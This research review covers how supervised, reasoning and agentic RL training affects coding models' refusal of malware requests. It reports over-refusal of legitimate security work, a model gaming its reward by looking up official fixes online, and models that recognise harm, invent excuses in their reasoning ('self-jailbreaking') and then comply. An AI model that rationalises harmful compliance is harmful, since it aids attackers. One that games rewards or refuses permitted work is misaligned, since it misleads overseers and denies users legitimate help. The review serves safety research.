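# Do reasoning-trained and agentic coding models comply with malware requests? The evidence since 2024

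## How coding models are trained, and what it means to refuse a malware request

A coding model is a large language model that its developer has specialised for writing, reading and repairing software. Some people ask it a single question and get a block of code back. Others run it as an agent inside a program called a harness, which gives it files and tools and lets it act in a loop. The model edits files, runs commands and reads the output until it submits its work.

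The ability to write code is also useful to criminals. A malware request is a request for working software meant to do harm, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, or a keylogger, which secretly records what someone types. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, with results that vary by model.

Since 2024, developers have focused much of their training effort on step-by-step reasoning and on software tasks that automatic tests can score. Many of the resulting models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their parameters. It is an open question whether this training also makes models more likely to write attack tools. The answer depends on what each training stage rewards and on the training that preceded it.

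### From raw text to a model that follows instructions

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and learns to predict the next one. Alibaba, a Chinese company, released Qwen3-Coder in July 2025, and its Qwen team reported pretraining the model on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code. Its smaller successor, Qwen3-Coder-Next, began from an existing general model. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a further "mid-training" stage on trillions of tokens, which covered 370 programming languages and included about 600 billion tokens of whole repositories (the full sets of files of software projects). At this point, a model only continues text. It learns to predict malicious scripts the same way it learns to predict sorting functions, so any tendency to refuse would have to come from examples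 of refusals in the training text.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer turns the pretrained model into an assistant by training it to imitate example answers. Qwen's examples for Qwen3-Coder-Next included in-house data with a focus on "alignment quality and safety behaviors", agent runs that had executed correctly, and coding questions answered from documentation. Qwen then had a simulated user try the proposed code and removed answers that did not work. A separate judging model ranked candidate answers on accuracy, usefulness and style. Both steps favour answers that complete a task. A well-written refusal would do badly in the simulated-user test, and Qwen's report does not state whether the safety examples had to pass it.

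Refusals come mainly from safety training. According to *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), developers usually start with a detailed written policy, then train the model to refuse or flag malicious requests, using human and synthetic examples derived from that policy. They can mix these examples into supervised fine-tuning, as Qwen appears to have done, add them at the end of training, or return to them several times. The timing matters a great deal because the effect of early safety examples has to last through all the training that follows. After supervised fine-tuning, the training goals Qwen describes are working and secure code, well-formed tool calls, good web pages and finished tasks.

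Qwen's training included secure-coding tasks, in which the model had to write code without vulnerabilities or repair code that had them. These tasks teach a model to protect the user's program, but they don't directly teach it whether to refuse when the user wants a program for attacking someone else.

### Reasoning traces and tested code

Many recent models write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step solution, before the final answer. Developers can train a weaker model to do this cheaply through distillation, which means fine-tuning it to imitate a stronger model's traces and answers. The best-known examples are the DeepSeek-R1 distillations, smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. The weaker model learns how the stronger one handles harmful requests only if the training examples include such requests. A set of mathematics and programming problems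 would contain hardly any.

Reasoning training and agentic training are separable. The 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder, for example, acts as an agent but runs only in what Qwen's model card calls non-thinking mode, so it writes no separate reasoning trace. Results from this model therefore cannot establish how reasoning traces affect refusals.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from its own attempts instead of copying someone else's. Given a short problem such as "write a function that converts dates from one format to another", the model writes several solutions. A computer runs each one against unit tests (small programs that compare the output with the right answer), and training makes the passing solutions more likely. In its announcement of Qwen3-Coder, Qwen describes suitable tasks as hard to solve and easy to verify, and argues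 that nearly all coding tasks fit this description, not just the competition puzzles that earlier work concentrated on.

Tests are a bottleneck because people cannot write them by hand at this scale. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen had its own models generate candidate tests and kept those on which independently produced solutions agreed most. The tasks covered several programming languages and everyday work such as using existing software libraries and handling files and data formats.

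### Agentic reinforcement learning and the Qwen3-Coder recipe

Unlike a short coding problem with one answer, real software work involves opening files, trying something, reading an error message and trying again. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes how to train a model for this. Each task consists of a written bug report, a copy of the repository in an isolated environment, and a set of tests that initially fail. The model can run shell commands, search, edit files and finally submit its change. The basic reward is 1 if the change passes the tests and 0 if it does not, minus a penalty for taking too many steps. Individual steps before submission receive no reward of their own. The model makes ten attempts at each task, and the training algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average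 and raises the probability of the better ones.

The Qwen team trained Qwen3-Coder this way on a large scale. According to Alibaba Cloud, the largest version has 480 billion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for any one token. To supply the feedback, the team built a system that ran 20,000 independent environments in parallel. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or the exact reward.

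The later *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* does give such details, for a model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The older model may have been trained differently. Qwen collected pull requests from GitHub, the code-hosting site. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, often linked to a description of the problem it solves. Qwen split each one into the broken state of the project, the fix, and the accompanying tests. An agent then built a working environment for the project, with a script that had to distinguish the broken state from the fixed one. Qwen also planted bugs in working projects, and kept a bug only if existing tests caught it and undoing the change fixed it. The appendix lists 807,693 tasks from real pull requests, across 52,960 repositories, and 851,898 tasks with planted bugs.

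The reward for a whole run depends on whether the model completes the task. Qwen added penalties for runs that exceeded the turn limit and for tool calls in an invalid format. During training, the average run grew from 50 turns to 130. The model also found ways to look up the official fix online instead of writing its own, which Qwen had to block. This kind of training pushes the model towards whatever passes the check, which covers only what its designers included.

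Qwen released a distilled model rather than the one that came out of agentic reinforcement learning. It trained separate experts for web development, user experience in coding tools, single-turn problems and software engineering, then distilled them all into the model from the supervised fine-tuning stage. The released model therefore learned only indirectly from the agentic expert, which matters when tracing the cause of a change in refusals.

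Other developers use much the same training stage. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agentic training across roughly 120,000 environments. *SWE-Universe* (2026) uses a pass-or-fail script as the reward and allows up to 200 turns. In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a fix must make the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. None of these checks, as described, involves a harmful request.

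### Refusal, compliance and failure

In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) divide harmful prompts into requests for executable code and requests for knowledge, such as an explanation of how keyloggers work. They pooled eight public collections of prompts and had five language models label each of the 6,675 prompts; the majority label was code for 4,748 and knowledge for 1,923. They argue that coding models should meet a higher standard of refusal than general chat assistants, because a program may run as written, whereas a person still has to turn an explanation into a tool. A single refusal rate over both kinds of request can hide the fact that a model refuses many requests for knowledge but few for code.

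A model refuses when it declines to give the harmful help requested, and its refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it declines. It complies when it gives that help. A model can also try to help and fail. For example, it might respond to a request for a keylogger by writing one, without objecting, that crashes on the first run. The attack has failed, but the model did not refuse, and the outcome is still not safe because the user might fix the bug. A more capable model that was equally willing to help would have written a working program.

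Suppose a model receives 100 malware requests. It refuses 20, writes broken programs for 50 and writes working programs for 30. Its refusal rate is 20%. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or tasks that end in the harmful result, is 30%. Someone who took the second figure to mean that the model refuses 70% of requests would overstate its refusal rate by 50 percentage points. If further training improved only the model's programming, so that all the broken programs worked, the attack success rate would rise to 80% while the refusal rate stayed at 20%. Coding training is meant to make models better at programming, so when a study of it reports only attack success, readers could mistake greater skill for fewer refusals.

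Some benchmarks count refusals separately from failed attempts. In the part of *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that asks agents to run dangerous code, every case is classed as rejection, execution failure or attack success. A script checks the agent's environment afterwards to determine, for instance, whether a protected file is gone. Benchmarks that rely on reading the code without running it provide weaker evidence of whether it would work. Studies also define attack success slightly differently, so interpreting a figure requires knowing the scoring rule used.

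### When a defender and a criminal send the same words

A request for ransomware to extort a hospital is easy to classify, but much security work is harder. Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and for much of the job these testers need the same tools as criminal attackers. OpenAI gives "Find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that may be defensive or harmful. Such requests are called dual-use because they can help both defenders and attackers, and it is impossible to tell from the text alone who is asking.

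Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another asking for the same actions, because the introductory wording differed. They conclude that a request's stated purpose is poor evidence, and propose judging its technical substance instead: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help defence, and how often legitimate users ask for it. By these criteria, checking a private codebase for common vulnerabilities contributes little to an attack, while writing exploits for the vulnerabilities found contributes much more, though a security tester might well ask for them.

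A model that refuses everything that sounds dangerous will also refuse legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened across 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which American student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. The refusal rate was higher when students stated that they had authorisation (21.8%) than when they did not (11.6%). The models date from 2024, so these percentages don't show how current systems behave. The study also counted vague, generic answers as refusals, and counting only open denials would have given lower figures.

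Newer models still refuse some authorised security work. OpenAI offered a separate version of GPT-5.5, called GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders who still met refusals when doing authorised work such as penetration testing.

If a model refuses fewer dual-use requests after a training stage, it may have become less cautious, or it may have stopped refusing requests from defenders. To tell the two apart, a test needs to include both clear malware requests and legitimate security requests.

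### Levels, changes and three hypotheses

The evidence on coding models addresses two different questions, and much confusion comes from answering one with data about the other. The first is about the level of compliance, meaning how often a released model complies with malware requests. Researchers measure it by sending the model a fixed set of requests and counting how many it fulfills. The level matters to people deciding whether to deploy a model or estimating what a criminal could get from it.

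The other question is how a particular training stage changed that rate. Answering it requires testing the same model before and after the stage, with the same requests, harness and scoring. Suppose one company's agentic model refuses 40% of malware requests and another company's chat model refuses 90%. Even if both rates are correct, the gap could come entirely from the second company's larger investment in safety data, not from agentic training.

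Golubev and colleagues measured how training changed a model's coding skill, though not its refusals. They tested four checkpoints (saved copies) of one 72-billion-parameter model on a standard set of real software bugs. The model solved 11.4% of the bugs at the start, 20.5% after fine-tuning on its own successful attempts, 35.7% after a first stage of reinforcement learning, and 39.0% after a second. The scores are not perfectly comparable, because the two middle checkpoints ran with a shorter limit on how much text they could take in. A refusal study with the same design would give malware requests to all four checkpoints.

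Outsiders can rarely do that with a commercial model. Qwen released Qwen3-Coder-Next as a base version and as a finished, instruction-tuned version, but comparing the two measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, with safety examples included somewhere along the way. Comparing the finished coder with Qwen's general-purpose Qwen3-Next model doesn't help much either, because the two share a base but were then trained differently, and neither is an earlier version of the other.

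Three hypotheses about the effect on refusals are worth testing. One is that task-reward training erodes them. A refusal earns no more reward than a broken program, so thousands of updates that favour finishing the task may make the model less likely to refuse. But the training tasks are overwhelmingly ordinary bug fixes. If the model sees no malware requests at this stage, its refusals of them are never directly penalised, and any erosion has to generalise from harmless work. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes gains in mathematics and general reasoning after agentic training on code, which suggests that skills generalise but leaves open whether refusals change too. If the erosion hypothesis is right, the checkpoint after reinforcement learning should refuse less often than the one before it.

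A rival hypothesis is that task rewards have little effect on refusals and that weak refusal has other causes. The developer may have used little safety data, chosen a permissive policy, or fine-tuned the model on examples in which the assistant never refuses. If so, the refusal rate should already be low when reinforcement learning begins and stay roughly flat throughout.

The remaining hypothesis is that reasoning raises the refusal rate in models whose safety training included reasoning about harmful requests, and has little effect on refusal in other models. A model that has learned to compare a request with a policy in its reasoning trace may identify what the requested program is for. A model trained to reason only about mathematics and code has not learned to make that comparison, and may use its reasoning to do the harmful task well.

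Different hypotheses can hold for different models, and more than one can partly hold for the same model. For example, a model could start refusing less often during agentic reinforcement learning, then return to its earlier refusal rate after a later round of safety training. Testing only the released model would detect neither change.

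## Experiments with supervised training on agent trajectories and reasoning traces

Supervised fine-tuning is the easiest training stage for outsiders to repeat because it needs only a file of example answers. Several research groups have used it to test models before and after training, a comparison that commercial releases rarely allow. They train on harmless material, either records of agents doing ordinary tasks or worked solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming.

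### Five models tuned on harmless agent runs

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of five chat models on CodeActInstruct, a dataset of agent trajectories. A trajectory records the task, the agent's actions and the result of each action in a single run. The tasks in CodeActInstruct are harmless, and the agent acts by writing code.

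Three of the models are open-weight, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The other two, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash, are closed models from OpenAI and Google. The group tested all five on more than 2,000 cases from RedCode-Exec, the part of Guo and colleagues' benchmark that asks an agent to run dangerous code, both before and after training. The last column of the table below is 100% minus the two published rates.

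| Model | Attack success, before → after | Refusal, before → after | Neither, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.38% → 66.06% | 15.17% → 2.60% | 41.45% → 31.34% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 63.29% → 72.39% | 13.70% → 1.48% | 23.01% → 26.13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.33% → 86.02% | 6.02% → 3.10% | 35.65% → 10.88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.09% → 41.96% | 40.05% → 37.01% | 29.86% → 21.03% |
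| Gemini-2.0-flash | 50.23% → 77.82% | 19.86% → 3.15% | 29.91% → 19.03% |

Every model refused less often after training and completed more of the harmful tasks. But the drop in refusals explains only part of the rise in attack success. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's attack success rose by almost 28 percentage points, while its refusals fell by only about 3 points because it had refused very little before training. Nearly all of its increase came from cases that had previously ended in neither refusal nor success. By contrast, GLM-4-9B-Chat's refusals fell by 12 points and its attack success rose by 9, so fewer refusals could account for the whole increase. Llama and Gemini fall in between, and GPT-4o-mini kept most of its refusals.

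Greater skill is the obvious explanation for the rest, since it can raise attack success while refusals stay the same. The group also tested the models on 124 harmless household tasks in a text simulation, which an agent solves by writing code. Qwen's success rate rose from 70.16% to 85.48%, and Gemini's from 50.80% to 83.87%. Llama's gain is unclear because one table gives 71.77% both before and after tuning, while another gives 84.3% after it. Skill may not explain all of the remaining increase in attack success, because the "neither" cases can include runs in which the agent did the task in a way that avoided the harm. If the agent stopped taking such care, those cases would also become successful attacks.

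The same study shows more clearly that attack success and refusal can change independently. The group tuned the three open-weight models on web-browsing trajectories and gave them 63 harmful web tasks, such as buying illegal goods. Attack success at least doubled in all three. Refusals fell from 31.75% to 7.94% in Llama but rose in the other two models. Qwen's refusals rose from 3.17% to 12.70% even as its attack success rose from 14.29% to 57.14%. On the web tasks, then, only one of the three models supports the claim that agentic tuning reduces refusals. The web agent also had standing instructions to try its best not to reject the user's demands, which probably kept all of these refusal rates low.

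RedCode-Exec measures whether an agent will run risky code on the machine it is working on, such as code that deletes the file holding user accounts. This differs from asking a model to write malware. Some of the requests that the benchmark classes as harmful are ones an administrator might make, such as copying a system configuration file to another folder. A model that stops refusing those requests has become less careful as an agent, but it may still refuse to write ransomware.

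The design also does not show whether agent trajectories in particular caused the loss of refusals. Hahm and colleagues compare tuned models with untuned ones, and they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on mathematics problems and medical knowledge also made chat models more harmful. The loss of refusals in their table could therefore result from any further fine-tuning that leaves out safety examples.

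### The opening words of a refusal

Hahm and colleagues point to the first few tokens of the response to explain why training on harmless agent runs reduces refusals. Each token shapes the ones after it, so an answer that opens with "I cannot" will usually go on to refuse. When the untuned Llama model refused a web task, it began with "I cannot" every time. On RedCode-Exec, 86% of its refusals began with "I can't".

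Agent trajectories start with a step towards the goal, and fine-tuning on them teaches the model to start that way too. On harmful web tasks, the tuned model gave much higher probability to opening tokens that begin the task. If this account is right, the model can still refuse but seldom writes the words that would lead to a refusal.

The group tested the idea by forcing the tuned Llama model to begin every response with "I can't". On the web tasks, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. On the code tasks, they rose only from 2.6% to 11.1%, and the model still completed 48.1% of the harmful tasks, compared with 63.4% without the forced opening. Its success on harmless household tasks fell from 84.3% to 46.8%. The first-token account therefore fits the web results well but fits the coding results, which matter most for malware, rather poorly.

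Longer openings worked better. An automatic search for opening sentences that raise refusals without hurting ordinary work brought the tuned Llama model's refusal rate on code tasks to 35.6%. For Gemini, where text could only be added to the user's prompt, the rate reached 69.5%. Both figures are well above the same models' refusal rates before any tuning (15.17% and 19.86%), so the method does more than restore the caution that training removed. The harmless tasks used to check for side effects were household chores like cooling a pan, which look nothing like attacks, so they don't show how often the added sentence would block legitimate security work.

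In the same study, the group also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect from a model's internal activity whether an instruction is harmful. In the tuned agents, the probe still responded strongly to words such as "hacking tools", even on tasks that the agent went on to complete. The agents' internal activity still contained the information that the request was harmful, but this information no longer influenced their responses enough to produce a refusal. This finding recurs in the research on reasoning.

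### Reasoning data and "self-jailbreaking"

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied the traces that reasoning models write before answering, after the models had been trained on harmless reasoning problems. The models often wrote that a request was harmful, then added an innocent explanation that the user never gave, and then complied. In one example, the request was for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, and the trace included the assumption that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the model produces the kind of excuse that a user would normally have to invent to get past a refusal.

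The experiments tested nine main reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the 313 harmful prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark. These prompts cover harm in general, including hate speech, non-violent crime and illegal goods, so the results are only indirect evidence about malware requests. Each model could write up to 500 tokens of reasoning. GPT-5 then scored the final answer, without the reasoning trace, from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert instructions).

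Attack success rates were below 5% for the parent models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models trained from them. One of the best documented reasoning models, s1.1-7B, had a rate of 80.2%. It is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on only 1,000 science and puzzle problems with reasoning traces.

These rates depend on a generous definition of success. Yong and Bach counted any score above 1 as a success, and a score of 2 means a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. An 80% attack success rate therefore does not mean that the model gave usable instructions 80% of the time. The gap between the parent and reasoning model is still far too large for the threshold to explain, since the same threshold applied to both.

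Self-jailbreaking accounted for between 20% and 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. GPT-5 was also used to detect it, by checking each trace for sentences that excuse a request already recognised as harmful. Yong and Bach compared its results with their own hand labels for 250 traces, which contained nearly 8,300 sentences. When GPT-5 flagged self-jailbreaking in a trace, it was right 93.9% of the time, and it found 93.0% of the traces that had any. It was a little less accurate at picking out the exact sentences, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 89.7%. This check did not cover the harmfulness scores behind the attack success rates.

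The excuses don't appear to be copied from the training data. Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 dataset for common phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" and found none. The models could also still identify harm. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal, and when asked directly whether the prompts were safe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. That last result is weaker than it looks, because every prompt was harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

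### Whether the excuses cause the compliance

A sentence in a reasoning trace can come before a harmful answer without causing it. The model might already be likely to comply when it writes the excuse. Yong and Bach have evidence both for and against the idea that such sentences cause the harmful answer.

To measure what was changing inside s1.1-7B, they first ran its parent model under instructions to comply and under instructions to refuse, and recorded the average difference in internal activity. This difference defines a "compliance" direction, and a model's activity at any moment has a score along it. They built a "perceived harmfulness" direction the same way, using instructions to classify prompts as unsafe or safe.

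Then they took 102 traces with hand-labelled excuses. At each excuse they paused the model and had it rewrite the sentence until it was no longer an excuse, leaving the preceding text unchanged. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. The rewritten ones changed the scores by −0.2 and 0.1, both within the margin of error of zero. Because the preceding text was identical, the excuse must have caused the shift. When they artificially raised the harmfulness score just after an excuse in a further test, the model refused more often.

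Other results from the same paper suggest that the excuses can explain only part of the compliance. The compliance score of s1.1-7B was already strongly positive at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, whereas its parent model's score was strongly negative. Training had therefore made the model more inclined to comply before any excuse appeared. Between 40% and 80% of successful attacks also had no excuse in the trace.

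Yong and Bach ran the most useful experiment on cause by changing the training data. They retrained the model from the same parent on the same 1,000 problems, plus 50 examples of reasoning about whether to refuse a harmful request. The attack success rate fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss in mathematics or science scores. In a Llama model they had trained themselves, the same method lowered the rate from 81.7% to 8.1%. On prompts written to get round refusals, the models trained with the added examples had higher rates, up to 24.6%, but these were still far lower than the rates for models trained without them.

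In about 37% of its safe answers, the repaired Qwen model made an excuse for complying in its trace but refused anyway. An excuse therefore isn't enough to produce compliance, and how strongly the model leans towards complying at the start seems to matter more. In one published example, the request was for a virus that infects a computer as it starts up. The repaired model considered offering general or historical information, recalled that its policies prohibit malicious software, and refused.

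This is good evidence for part of the third hypothesis above, that reasoning helps refusal only in models that have practised reasoning about harmful requests. It also suggests that a low refusal rate in a released reasoning model is more likely to reflect an omission in training than an unavoidable effect of it. Fifty examples are very few, at least for a model of this size trained on so little data. The same number may not be enough for a model trained on hundreds of thousands of tasks, as in Qwen's agentic training.

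### The same problems with and without traces

In the s1.1 experiments, the model learned new material and a new format at once. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They had Qwen3-32B write a long reasoning trace and a worked solution for each of 20,480 mathematics questions, and kept only correct answers. They then made a second copy of the dataset with the same questions and solutions but no traces.

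The group trained three models on each copy and tested them on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts. Attack success rose substantially in all three after training with traces, and much less after training without them. An answer counted as a success only if the judge, GPT-4.1, rated it 5 out of 5. The effect of reasoning traces therefore does not depend on counting slightly helpful answers, a possibility that Yong and Bach's figures left open.

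Self-rationalisation, such as a claim that the answer is "for educational purposes", also became more common. Automatic pattern matching detected it in 6.3% of responses before either kind of training, 31.0% after training without traces and 67.3% after training with traces. Across the saved checkpoints of the trace-trained model, the frequency of these phrases was strongly correlated with the attack success rate (a correlation of 0.979).

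Ren and colleagues hypothesise that the damage comes from habits the model learns from long traces. Training on traces in which a model tries one approach, hits an obstacle and looks for another way teaches persistence, and for a harmful request the obstacle is the model's own tendency to refuse. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in length. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, so the model trained on traces imitated far more text per question, and that alone may have moved it further from its starting behaviour. A phrase-matching program also has more chances to find an excuse in a longer response.

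A second limit is that all three models were pretrained base models that had not gone through chat training. They still refused some harmful requests, often briefly and directly. The experiment shows that training on traces can weaken this early tendency to refuse, but it doesn't measure the effect on the stronger refusals that developers add on purpose.

### Switching the trace on and off

Training on reasoning traces changes a model's parameters and also makes the model write a trace before it answers. Some recent models allow a test of the second change alone. Qwen3, for example, has a setting that turns reasoning on or off without changing the parameters. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used this setting to test four sizes of the model. An automated judge marked each final answer as safe or unsafe, with "unsafe" meaning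 that the answer gave real help with a harmful request.

| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Reasoning made the answers less safe at every size, though for the largest model the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the judge also counted harmful help inside the trace, the differences were larger, between 5.2 and 13.4 points. This matters for open-weight models because their users can read the trace, and a model might work out harmful content there before refusing in its answer.

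These changes are small compared with the jump from under 5% to over 60% that Yong and Bach reported. The models and prompts differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that writing a trace raises compliance slightly, and that most of the increase in models like s1.1-7B comes from fine-tuning's changes to the parameters. Qwen3 probably also had more safety training than a model fine-tuned on 1,000 science problems, which would make its reasoning less risky.

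### Where refusal fades

The sentence-by-sentence scores in s1.1-7B suggest a gradual process in which each excuse makes the request seem a little less harmful. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) reports a more abrupt process in other reasoning models, including the 7- and 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillations.

A linear probe trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether it was about to refuse gave a refusal score between 0 and 1 at every token, from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning trace. In poorly aligned models, the score rose as the model processed a harmful request and reasoned about it, then levelled off about as high as in models that refuse reliably. It fell sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed text that marks the end of the trace and the start of the answer. Models with better safety records, such as the reasoning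 version of Qwen3, had little or no drop there.

The probe could have learned to detect harmful subject matter instead of an intention to refuse, because its training examples of refusals came from a set of harmful prompts and its examples of normal answers came from ordinary chat. If so, the high plateau in the middle of the trace means only that the model was processing a harmful topic. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples, but refusals and harmful topics also coincide in those examples, so the accuracy doesn't show which one it detects.

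Yin and colleagues also present evidence that depends less on how the probe is interpreted. To find what caused the drop, they examined the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and found that a small number pushed the refusal score down at the end of the trace. Switching off 3% of the heads changed what the models wrote, bringing attack success below 10%. Cutting the trace short and making the model answer immediately also led to more refusals. Yong and Bach cite the same result from SafeChain, a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, in which reasoning models became substantially safer when forced to skip their reasoning.

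The gradual and sudden accounts are compatible. Excuses could weaken a model's assessment of harm during the reasoning trace, and what remains of that assessment could then be lost in the switch from thinking to answering. But the two groups used different models and measures, and neither has tested both effects on the same traces. They do agree that these models usually detect the harm and comply anyway.

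### The DeepSeek-R1 distillations and their parents

The DeepSeek-R1 distillations comply with many harmful requests, and people often cite them as proof that reasoning training destroys safety. Yong and Bach tested two of them, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, and both showed high attack success and self-jailbreaking. Yin and colleagues found the drop in refusal at the end of the reasoning trace in models from the same series.

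Whether distillation made them this way depends on the parent model. If DeepSeek started with a pretrained base model that had no chat safety training, the distilled model would have had few refusals to lose. The chat model from the same family would be its sibling, as Qwen3-Next is to Qwen3-Coder-Next, and would have had safety training that the distilled model never had. A large gap in refusals between the two would show that the distilled model lacks the effects of that training, but not that distillation removed them. If DeepSeek instead started with the chat model, the gap would show how refusals changed from before distillation to after.

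This literature doesn't identify parent models clearly enough to determine whether every one was a base model or a chat model. Yong and Bach list the parent of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation only as "Qwen" and the parent of the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation as "Llama-3.1". For the s1 models they specify "Qwen2.5-Instruct", the chat version, which suggests that the plainer names refer to base models. But according to a footnote about another model, a Qwen distillation was derived from Qwen2.5-Instruct.

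They also report that all the "base" models they used for comparison had attack success rates under 5%, which would be unlikely for models fresh from pretraining. When Latif and colleagues tested the pretrained version of OLMo 3, an open model from a different developer, 35% to 39% of its answers were unsafe. The comparison models were therefore probably chat models. For any distillation that began from a pretrained model, the reported jump would then be a difference between two models derived from the same pretrained model, rather than a change from before to after distillation.

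The s1.1 result is more reliable because Yong and Bach retrained the model themselves from a known parent. Claims about erosion should rest on s1.1 and on Hahm and colleagues' five models. The DeepSeek distillations are evidence about the level of compliance in popular open-weight models.

Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which fine-tuning the distilled models on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning made them safer and preserved their reasoning ability. They also compared several safety-training methods on StrongREJECT. Attack success was 22.3% for a model trained with SafeChain's data and 0.3% for the best alternative. These figures cover harmful requests in general, with no separate rate for cyberattacks or malware. Young and Moody's distinction between requests for code and requests for knowledge is a reason not to assume that the overall rate applies to cyberattacks or malware.

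### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on trajectories or traces trains a model in how to begin each response, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards provides no openings to copy. If a model never begins a bug fix with "I cannot", there is no such opening for the training to make less likely, so the mechanism that Hahm and colleagues describe for reducing refusals may not exist in the same form. The persistence that Ren and colleagues blame might well develop under reinforcement learning too, since long, persistent attempts can earn the reward, but their experiments don't test this.

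A few models in these studies were trained with reinforcement learning, but their results don't isolate its effect. Yong and Bach list Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B as trained by reinforcement learning alone and find that it self-jailbreaks. But Nvidia started from a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, which may already have behaved this way. The parent of the other such model, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, is listed only as "Qwen3", which raises the same doubt as with the distillations.

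OLMo 3 comes closer, because its developers released checkpoints from each training stage. Latif and colleagues tested a chat branch and a reasoning branch on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning, 3.0% of the chat model's answers and 8.9% of the reasoning model's were unsafe, compared with 39.0% for the pretrained model, so reasoning data did not prevent a large improvement. Unsafe answers became more common in both branches after the next stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then less common after reinforcement learning. The final rates were 3.9% for the chat model and 7.6% for the reasoning model. The chat model therefore gave the fewest unsafe answers after supervised fine-tuning, while the reasoning model gave the fewest after reinforcement learning. The branches differ in their data and objectives, as Latif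 and colleagues stress, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of reasoning.

The imitation experiments apply directly to at least one agentic coder, Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose last major training stage was distillation from several expert models. If the experts' outputs were all completed tasks, the model could have started refusing less often, as Hahm and colleagues' models did, though mixing in some well-chosen refusals could have prevented almost all of that decline.

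## Theory and experiments on reinforcement learning with tested code

Many versions of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) include a KL penalty, a term that lowers the score as the model moves away from its starting behaviour. If the starting model already refuses harmful requests, a strong enough penalty might preserve the refusals while the model learns to program. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, made this argument mathematically and compared models before and after RLVR. They conclude that RLVR preserves safety, whereas supervised fine-tuning damages it.

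### From the training objective to a claim about safety

In the form that Cho and colleagues analyse, RLVR maximises this quantity:

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how large the penalty is for a given KL divergence.

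To make the problem solvable, they simplify how a model answers. The model first picks a path, meaning a general course for the answer, such as refusing or starting to write code. It then fills in the words. For a given prompt, each path has a fixed chance of earning the reward and a fixed chance of being safe, so training can only change how often the model takes each path. Under these assumptions the best possible policy has an exact form:

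new probability of a path = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

The reward is a path's chance of success. Training multiplies each path's old probability by exp(reward ÷ β), which grows with the reward, and divides by Z so that the new probabilities add up to 1. A path that the starting model never takes keeps a probability of zero.

The effect on safety follows from this formula:

change in safety = covariance of safety and weight ÷ average weight

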